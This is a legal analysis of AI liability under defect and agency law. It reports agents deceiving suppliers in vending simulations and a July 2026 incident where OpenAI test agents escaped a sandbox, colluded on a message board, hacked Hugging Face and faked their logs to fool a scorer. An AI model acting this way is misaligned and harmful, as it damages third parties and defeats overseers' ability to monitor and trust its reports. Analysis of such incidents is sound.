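# Product defect or autonomous agent: two legal frames for AI misbehavior

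## Two legal descriptions of an AI system that causes harm

When an AI system deceives someone, injures a user or breaks into a computer, lawyers, courts and legislators mostly describe the event in one of two ways. The defect frame treats the misbehavior as a fault in a product, for which the maker or seller is responsible. The agent frame treats it as conduct, which a court judges much as it would a person's and then attributes to a company or, in some proposals, to the AI itself. Both frames can fit the same event, but they differ in who is sued, what must be proved and what remedies are available.

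A hypothetical case shows the difference. A bakery buys a purchasing agent, an AI system that emails suppliers, haggles and places orders without supervision. The company that built the system is the developer ("provider" in EU law), and the bakery, which uses it, is the deployer. The owner tells the agent to get flour as cheaply as it can. The agent tells a mill by email that a competitor has offered the same flour for 20 percent less, although no competitor has made an offer. The mill matches the price and earns $10,000 less that year than it otherwise would have. Nobody at the bakery or the developer told the agent to lie or knew that it had.

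Real models behave like this in simulations. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, gave three new models $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as they could. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

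If the flour story is described as a product defect, the developer sold a purchasing tool that invents quotes, as another company might sell a scale that reads light. The mill's lawyer looks for what is wrong with the tool and how the developer could have built it better. If the story is described as an agent's wrong, someone acting for the bakery lied to get a better price. The lawyer then asks whether the bakery is liable for the lie, as it would be if a clerk in its purchasing office had sent the same email.

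### Three kinds of defect

American courts take much of their product law from the "restatements" of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sorts product defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a car that leaves the factory with a cracked axle. A design defect is in the plan itself, so every unit shares it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction.

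If one bakery received a corrupted copy of the purchasing agent and only that copy invented quotes, the defect would be in manufacturing. If every copy invents quotes because the developer's training rewarded low prices and did not penalize inventing them, the defect is in the design. If the developer saw this behavior in its own tests and sold the agent without disclosing it, the mill could also claim a failure to warn.

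The type of defect determines what the plaintiff must prove. Strict liability, which requires no proof that the defendant was careless, applies to manufacturing defects. Courts commonly apply the risk-utility test to design defects, including in lawsuits over chatbots. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at a justified cost. Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than faulty components, so they usually count as design defects. Because the risk-utility test is close to asking whether the developer was careless, strict product liability helps victims of AI systems less than its name suggests.

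Negligence, the default rule outside product law, is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Under the Learned Hand test, one classic way to decide what care was reasonable, a defendant who skipped a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that 1,000 businesses use the purchasing agent and that each has a 5 percent chance per year of cheating a supplier out of $10,000. The expected loss is $500 per business, or $500,000 a year in all. If a filter that checks quotes before the agent sends them would prevent these losses for $100,000 a year, the developer should have built it. The mill would have trouble applying the test because it does not know any of these numbers, though the developer may.

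Even under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove a defect, causation and damage. Open Casebook, a site for free law-school texts, notes that products that work exactly as they should can also injure people. The bakery might argue that its agent worked as it should, since it was supposed to get cheap flour and did. A bigger problem for the mill is that the Restatement's basic rule, reproduced in a course outline from NYU Law (2014), covers "harm to persons or property", and the mill has lost only money. American product law usually leaves such losses to contract and fraud. The defect frame therefore suits a chatbot that injures its user much better than it suits software that cheats a business.

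### Where intent matters

Fraud would cover the mill's loss, but it requires a particular state of mind. The speaker must know that the statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and must intend the listener to rely on it. Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind. Defect law does not, so a court can find a design defective without asking what anybody wanted. Negligence does not require one either. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) quotes a standard tort handbook's statement that in negligence "conduct is everything".

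The mill seems to have no fraud claim, because the bakery's owner did not intend a lie and the software, on the usual view, intends nothing. The mill would have a claim if the bakery had employed a human buyer, so the bakery appears to have avoided it by using software instead. Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules that depend on intention might immunize the use of AI in this way.

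Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the gap is smaller than it looks. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and they impute it to corporations, which have no minds, by treating employees' knowledge as the company's own. On their account, a judge has to decide whether treating the purchasing agent's email as intentional serves the purpose of the rule in question, and need not settle whether the agent "really" meant to deceive the mill. For fraud, that purpose is to protect people who reasonably rely on what others tell them. Gervais and Nay do not extend this approach to punishing machines. For crimes, they ask whether the people who deployed the system consciously disregarded a serious risk.

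### Three versions of the agent frame

People who say that the law should treat AI systems "as agents" can mean different things, and they often use arguments for one version to support another.

**The AI's acts bind or burden its principal.** Agency law applies when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes how it might apply to software. A principal can grant actual authority through instructions or settings, or by letting the agent do a kind of task repeatedly. It can create apparent authority by leading outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent speaks for it. It can also ratify an unauthorized act afterwards by knowingly keeping the benefits. The bakery gave its agent a mailbox and a budget, so it would have difficulty denying the flour contract. The lie itself falls under vicarious liability, which makes one party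 liable for another's wrong, as an employer can be for an employee's. The employer is not liable for acts wholly outside the scope of employment. Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI agent's standing instructions could define that scope, so a broad mandate such as "get the best price" would expose the deployer to more liability.

Agency law fits AI systems imperfectly. In the standard definition, an agent consents to act for the principal, which software cannot do in any ordinary sense, and an employer's vicarious liability presupposes that the employee committed a wrong. It can also be unclear who the principal is. A developer can configure a shopping agent to favor retailers that share revenue with it, through instructions that the user never sees. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Christina Lee's argument that agency law has no category for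 such developers, whom she calls "shadow principals." In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl object to a "duck test" under which software that behaves like a human agent counts as one. They would rather constrain the software by technical means, such as having it explain its plan before it acts.

**The company pays if its AI's conduct falls short of a human standard.** This approach doesn't require treating the software as an employee. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that they hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards of care. Their guiding principle is that no one should get a lighter duty by substituting an AI for a person. Under that principle, the bakery's software may not invent a rival offer if a human buyer may not.

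The right standard is less clear. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that the "reasonable person" of negligence and the "guilty mind" of criminal law are both built around humans. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), considers holding specialized agents to a higher standard than general ones, as courts do with human specialists, but notes that well-resourced companies might then leave the specialized work to poorer ones that build less safe agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" based on how the developer built the system, including whether it asks for confirmation and keeps logs, because few judges or juries have the expertise to rate a model's outputs. That inquiry is hard to distinguish from one into defective design. Ayres and Balkin, discussing false statements about people, likewise compare the language model to a defectively designed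 product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist.

**The AI itself owes duties.** *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey the law and, in high-stakes uses, to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would help their principals. A law-following purchasing agent would refuse to invent the quote, whatever the bakery had told it about price. The proposal includes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons.

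Giving an AI system a legal duty would not make it possible to sue it. No legal system now lets anyone sue an AI, which has no money to pay damages and cannot appear in court. Gervais and Nay note that an AI system can operate a limited liability company under the law of several US states, but the company would then be the defendant. Legal personhood alone would not help the mill much either. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

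### Liability, recall, testing and containment

The choice of frame affects both who pays the mill and what must be proved. Under the defect frame, liability tends to fall on the developer and requires proof of a fault in the product, while under agency law it tends to fall on the deployer and requires proof that the agent did wrong in the course of its job.

Recall means getting back or disabling a product already in users' hands, and withdrawal means stopping further supply. Both fit the defect frame, because a design defect in one bakery's purchasing agent is a defect in every copy of it. The analogy to a human employee is misleading here. An employer who dismisses a dishonest clerk has no reason to suspect clerks elsewhere, but when a purchasing agent misbehaves, there is good reason to suspect the agents other customers use, because they run the same model.

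Both frames impose testing duties, but on different people. A manufacturer has to look for foreseeable dangers before it sells a product. A principal has to take care in training and supervising its agents, a duty that Ayres and Balkin extend to companies that use AI. The bakery can read the agent's emails, but it can't run thousands of trial negotiations to find out how often the model lies, as the developer can.

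Containment covers the measures that keep an AI system from acting outside its assigned systems and tasks. Suppose the purchasing agent couldn't negotiate a lower price and broke into the mill's computers to read its price list. The bakery would argue that the break-in was outside the scope of employment because it was not part of buying flour, and it might avoid liability. In a claim against the developer, the same break-in would be strong evidence that the product lacked a safeguard. As an agent strays further from its assignment, the case for vicarious liability weakens and the case for a defect strengthens. In July 2026, OpenAI agents did break into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

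### Why deception is the hard case

A model behaves deceptively when it causes false beliefs in a way that serves its task or goal, whether in its users, developers or testers or in an outsider like the mill. The term applies whether or not the model is conscious. Most product faults look accidental, but deception looks intentional, and under the tests courts apply to people it often seems to be fairly good evidence of intent.

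Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on this point. In one, an AI agent had to build a small web server while files repeatedly went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. Over 50 trials, the agent constantly changed its methods but never swapped its goal for an easier one. Courts treat that pattern in a human defendant as a sign of purpose. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license 100 times. One had instructions to keep costs low and the other to maximize revenue. Neither had instructions to mislead, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints, which is mild bluffing by the standards of human negotiation. These controlled demonstrations covered a narrow set of tasks, and an AI coding tool generated, ran and first evaluated them with little human steering, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

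The vending-machine simulations are harder to dismiss. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier Andon Labs test in which Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitors' quotes, almost exactly as in the flour case. It also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway. In a case against a human manager, a prosecutor could use a note like that as evidence that the manager knew the conduct might be illegal.

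Unlike an employer, who hires someone with a character already formed, the developer of Opus 5 trained it, and that training produced its habit of inventing quotes, whether or not anyone wanted it. Different training produces different habits. In a previous round of the same competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cited only real prices and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented quotes, although GPT-5.5 did join price cartels. A plaintiff could use this as evidence of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a model that does the job at least as well without inventing quotes. The same behavior thus supports both a finding of something like intent and a finding of defect.

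Deception also interferes with the remedies. An inspector can catch a scale that reads light because the fault also appears during the inspection. But a model that detects a test might quote only real prices until the test is over, so the developer's clean results would prove little about how the model will behave for the bakery that bought it.

### Whether existing tort law can cope

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, includes negligence and product liability. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law needs only "targeted refinements". He reasons that developers, like manufacturers, can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that deployers should be liable when they knowingly take a risk. If the developer had clearly warned the bakery that the agent sometimes invents quotes, much of the blame would shift to the bakery under Herbosch's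 reasoning.

He proposes two main changes. Courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would restore strict liability. Where nobody can say whether better training would have prevented the harm, they could borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which multiplies the loss by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. If there is a 40 percent chance that careless training caused the agent's lie, the mill recovers $4,000 of its $10,000 loss. The first change may not apply to the flour case, though, because an agent can learn to lie from a reward for low prices even when its data is adequate.

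The opposing view is that the law's basic assumptions fail for AI agents. As The Regulatory Review presents it, tort law relies on a link between human intent and harm, but AI agents produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated. Scholars who hold this view have proposed legal personhood for AI systems, new balancing tests, and strict liability of the kind that applies to abnormally dangerous activities. The objection overstates the role of intent in tort law, since neither negligence nor product liability requires it. It is stronger for fraud and agency law, where the flour case belongs.

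Herbosch limits his claim to present and foreseeable systems, which he takes to be "weak" AI, good at specific tasks but without general intelligence. If capabilities keep advancing, he writes, the law may have to look more at the agent's own behavior and less at the humans around it. A model that runs a business for a simulated year and works out for itself which lies to tell its suppliers is already quite different from the spam filter he uses to explain what AI is.

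## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and the lawsuit over it

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was a research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents, which OpenAI did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to capture a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment without direct internet access, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work so that it could measure their full ability. Within a week, hundreds of the agents had escaped the sandbox and were attacking Hugging Face.

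Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the METR investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could strike non-public information from their text. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. The two accounts agree on the main events, but OpenAI supplied the records for both.

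### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The intrusion began with ExploitGym tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The instructions allow agents to use only the specified flaw, and some targets cannot be exploited through it. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that could not succeed within the rules looked for ways to cheat, and some of them had budgets for days of work.

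OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each from the rest. On July 8, according to METR, an agent that was stuck left a note in an internal service that the agents used to install software, asking for ideas. Others replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They divided up work, followed coordinators and recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' scores.

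On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers through flaws in its software. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. METR counts about 700 participants. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the board for some hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

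Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the breach three days later, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Its staff had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff switched to an open model. On July 19, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's systems led OpenAI's responders to a store of credentials. Hugging Face recognized some of them as ones its attacker had taken, which is how OpenAI learned of its own part on July 20. OpenAI told the public the next day.

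Few of the agents seem to have wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake. METR used its software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct flags without doing the tasks, but they worked on falsifying the record of their actions because they believed the scorer would read it and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's setup included no such check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries, all of them small trials.

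Most of this deception targeted a machine, but some of it could have reached people. For example, one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. Neither METR nor OpenAI found much evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers at OpenAI. However, METR's search would probably have missed a very good falsification, which weakens that finding.

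### Conduct or malfunction

The agents reasoned in writing as they worked, and parts of the text read like admissions. METR quotes one agent as writing, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data, and a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, although both were working from a computer the agents had hacked. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

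A prosecutor who found such notes on a human employee's laptop could easily prove that the employee knew what he was doing. METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, though it examined this question in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

OpenAI's account of the training makes the same behavior look more like a manufacturing problem in the everyday sense. Training sometimes rewarded agents when they broke out of their assigned tools to finish a task, which made the behavior more likely. Such probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. The model had also trained during a period when an earlier message board was open. By July, then, the agents were doing something their training had reinforced, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had wanted that.

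OpenAI's report uses both frames. It calls the incident the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", but elsewhere treats the behavior as reward hacking, the long-standing tendency of trained systems to earn reward in unintended ways. Hugging Face wrote of matching "the adversary's speed", while state officials have talked more about safeguards. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the company had "released" an experimental model that operated without adequate safeguards. The research model had not in fact been released, and a product claim would depend on its release. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General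 Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites a "complete lack of oversight" as the reason.

### What OpenAI knew before July 8

Liability under most computer-crime laws depends on what someone knew or intended. If the agents' own text does not count as evidence of either, the question becomes what people at OpenAI knew. According to OpenAI, warnings had been arriving since May.

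That month, agents in training that could not reach the files they needed began leaving one another notes in the same internal service. By May 26, agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and around then an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) brought that decision to wider notice.

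The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. On July 5 responders discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They restricted the requests agents could make to the replacement service and reported the vulnerability to the original service's maker. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new message board on July 8.

OpenAI says that the board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This is plausible but reflects poorly on the company, since its own responders had identified the board on June 27. One team had seen internet access in May, the on-call staff had seen the board in June, and the July responders had seen the compromise. Perhaps nobody had connected these observations. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have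 prompted it to respond sooner.

These employees had mostly seen agents attack OpenAI. In May, agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on its site, which OpenAI considers unconnected with the July intrusion. The report leaves open whether any employee noticed at the time. The answer could matter a good deal in court because it would bear on whether anyone expected agents to attack Hugging Face next.

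### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and for computing power worth $100 million. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Hugging Face did not sue over the summer. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because the obvious plaintiff was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

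LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer-crime statute. Among other things, the section forbids accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". The system's owner can sue under the section, but LASST does not own any of the systems, so it needed another legal basis for its suit.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" and "unfair" business practices and treats a violation of almost any other statute as unlawful. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under this law. LASST is seeking an injunction and its legal fees.

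The plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says the intrusion diverted dozens of hours of staff time from other projects. According to Bot Mutiny, the staff used those hours to explain the incident to officials, other organizations and the public, and had held three briefings by the time of the complaint. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted a doctors' association as a plaintiff because its staff had spent some 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve the organization's existing mission and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably question whether briefing people about AI accidents took staff away from LASST's normal work or was part of it.

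The word "knowingly" looks like the harder problem. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

The first allegation attributes the software's knowledge to the company, as courts do with an employee's knowledge. METR's quotations support it about as well as written evidence could, but its legal basis is weaker. Section 502 applies to a "person" who commits one of the listed acts, and the rules for attributing knowledge assume that the agent is also a person. Those rules also make an exception for agents who work against their principal. For example, a shop is not treated as knowing what its cashier knows about the money she is stealing from it. OpenAI could argue that this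 exception covers AI agents that were cheating on its test and faking the records it kept of them. It would be odd, though, if the agents' deception of OpenAI protected the company from liability to Hugging Face.

The second allegation concerns people. Under the California Penal Code, a person acts "knowingly" if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know that the act is a crime. The relevant fact here is that agents were entering Hugging Face's computers without permission. If OpenAI's chronology is right, nobody at OpenAI knew this until July 20, a week after the access had ended.

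The remaining theory is willful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway is only recklessness. LASST can point to the decision on June 27 to let the test continue, and to the restart on July 7, two days after the discovery of a serious compromise. But in between, OpenAI's staff investigated, closed the hole they had found and told the service's maker about it, which people trying to avoid knowledge don't usually do. On the published facts, OpenAI looks more careless, or perhaps reckless, than willfully blind. Internal messages could change that if the case reaches discovery.

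LASST can avoid this problem by relying on the other half of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair practices even if they violate no other statute. It argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the harms of its unsafe decisions. California courts have never settled on one test of unfairness. Under one version, they weigh the usefulness of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm. This is close to the risk-utility test for design defects and does not depend on anybody's knowledge, so LASST could plausibly win on unfairness even if it loses the argument about hacking.

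The main injunction LASST seeks would forbid OpenAI to "knowingly" access computers without authorization, whether directly or through AI agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Much of this repeats section 502, and judges are wary of orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law, but the order would add the threat of contempt. It would also keep the knowledge requirement that makes LASST's case so difficult, so another accidental escape might not violate it, though OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance a second time. To show that a repeat is likely, LASST lists incidents that came to light after July, including an attack on the software repository RubyGems in May and intrusions into Australian government websites (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*).

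In OpenAI's first reply, spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". In early October the case was at the complaint stage. CNBC, whose coverage Constantin cites, described it as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its own rogue systems.

### What California's "autonomy" statute removes

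LASST expects OpenAI to blame the agents for the intrusion. To block that defense, it relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under that section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

The defense would have had some force without the statute. Tort law often releases a careless defendant when an independent wrongdoer steps in between the carelessness and the harm. If a warehouse leaves its gate open and a thief takes a truck and robs a bank with it, the bank will have difficulty suing the warehouse. A developer could try to argue that its AI system is like the thief. Section 1714.46 bars both developers and users from making that argument, so it rules out the version of the agent frame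 in which the AI is the wrongdoer and the company is a bystander.

The section does not make anyone liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove every element of some other claim. It also preserves other defenses, along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that whoever left Hugging Face credentials on the open internet shares the blame. Above all, although OpenAI cannot use the defense that the agents acted by themselves, it can still say that nobody there knew about the attack. That would be a denial that it acted "knowingly", which LASST has to prove, though a jury might hear much the same story in both arguments.

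In the flour case, too, the bakery could not excuse itself by saying that its purchasing agent had invented the rival quote on its own initiative. But the mill would still need to show the intent that fraud requires, and section 1714.46 does not supply it. The section would help a plaintiff much more in a negligence claim, which does not require intent.

The section also fits this lawsuit awkwardly, because it refers to AI that caused harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's harm consists of the hours its staff spent afterwards. A court could treat those hours as harm the AI caused, or could find that LASST caused them by deciding to respond. Hugging Face would not have this difficulty if it sued.

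### Whose knowledge counts under federal and British law

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and thereby obtains information. If 700 human testers on OpenAI's payroll had done what the agents did, the government could charge each of them, because each would have intended the access. It could also charge OpenAI, because federal law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. But the agents are software and cannot commit the offense, so they have committed no crime that the law could attribute to OpenAI.

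Prosecutors would then have to look for intent among the engineers who started the tests. A separate federal rule covers people who willfully get someone or something else to carry out a crime for them. It would easily apply to an engineer who told an agent to break into Hugging Face, but the engineers who started the July 7 tests apparently intended the agents to attack practice targets that OpenAI controlled.

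The government might try to establish OpenAI's intent by combining what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed something similar in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where the charge was failure to report large cash withdrawals and no single employee may have known all the relevant facts. Other courts have been reluctant to infer intent this way. Even the combined knowledge might not be enough in this case. Together, OpenAI's employees knew that its agents could reach the internet, were communicating with one another and had seized control of an internal service. One can infer from this that the agents might attack an outsider, but not that anyone meant them to.

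Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. A person commits the basic offense by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows this at the time. An engineer who launches ExploitGym causes a computer to perform a function and intends to access programs, but the intended access is to the practice targets and is authorized. A more serious offense in the statute covers recklessness, but only about whether the conduct will impair a computer. The defendant must still know that the conduct is unauthorized.

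British law is also stricter about whose state of mind counts as the company's. Traditionally, a company has a guilty mind only if its directors or others who direct its affairs have one, although Parliament has begun to extend this to senior managers. The on-call staff who let the June run continue would hardly qualify. American law can attribute the knowledge of quite junior employees to the company. OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not appreciate the message board would therefore help it more under British law than under American law.

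Gervais and Nay's test for crimes, conscious disregard of a serious risk, would fit OpenAI's situation far better than either statute does. A prosecutor could argue that the events of June 27 and July 7 show such disregard, without having to argue that they show knowledge. But this is a test of recklessness, and both statutes require intentional access. Judges cannot easily substitute the looser standard in a criminal case, because defendants are entitled to rely on the words of the statute.

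### Whether a defect claim was available

The defect frame avoids computer-crime law's problem with intent, which product law does not require, but it is hard to apply to this attack for another reason. Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that only a small number of OpenAI employees used. Similarly, a car company that crashes an experimental car into a neighbor's wall has to pay for the wall, but the neighbor's claim rests on careless driving or testing because the company never put the car on the market.

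The other 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell. According to OpenAI, one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face production worker, and others read or copied small amounts of protected data. A product claim based on this would be weak, because OpenAI was running the model itself, without the classifiers and other safeguards included in the version customers get. In product cases, courts judge a product by its condition when it left the seller.

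OpenAI has published evidence on how much those safeguards matter. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This helps OpenAI against a product claim, since the product it sells appears to be much safer than the system that attacked Hugging Face. The same figure would help the plaintiff in a negligence claim, because under the Learned Hand test a careful company takes a precaution that costs almost nothing and cuts the risk a hundredfold.

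OpenAI would answer that it was testing for maximum ability and needed the safeguards off. That is a reasonable argument for removing the filters that refuse hacking tasks, since a test of hacking is useless if the model refuses to hack, but it is a less convincing reason to omit an instruction to stay within bounds. The hundredfold reduction comes from preliminary experiments and offers only limited reassurance. If it had applied in July, 700 attackers would have become 7. Even 7 might have been enough, because single agents found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and the rest copied them.

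A negligence claim does not depend on a sale, and it suits the facts better than anything else discussed here because a company ran a dangerous test, had warnings that its containment was failing, and restarted the test after an incomplete repair. The main obstacle is the type of loss. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and secure its systems, but no one was hurt, and copying data does not destroy it. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), gas escaping from a storage facility had driven residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood, and local businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence without injury to people or property.

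Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses did, because the agents entered its systems, ran programs there and modified a private repository. It could call this property damage. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which also doesn't require a sale, would raise the same question, because it covers activities that threaten physical harm.

Computer-crime statutes cover well the losses that tort law handles awkwardly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, and it expressly counts the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. But the victim must prove a violation, which again requires intentional access. Congress also barred suits under the act for "negligent design or manufacture" of software. To recover those costs under the act, Hugging Face would therefore have to show that somebody meant to break in, not just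 that OpenAI had built its agents or its sandbox badly.

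## Companies held to their AI's acts: Air Canada and Workday

Intent matters much less when a claim requires only carelessness or a discriminatory result. Two such cases, one about a refund and the other about job applications, have become the standard examples of companies answering for what their AI does.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a trip from Vancouver to Toronto. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the discounts some airlines give people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the site where Air Canada stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the refund, but Air Canada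 refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words."

Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." Those words are Rivers's paraphrase, though many accounts attribute them to the airline. The argument would probably have failed for a human agent too, since companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

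Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on that information. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

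The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline defended itself poorly. Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, rather than as the mistake of an employee. He did not look for a defect in the chatbot because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

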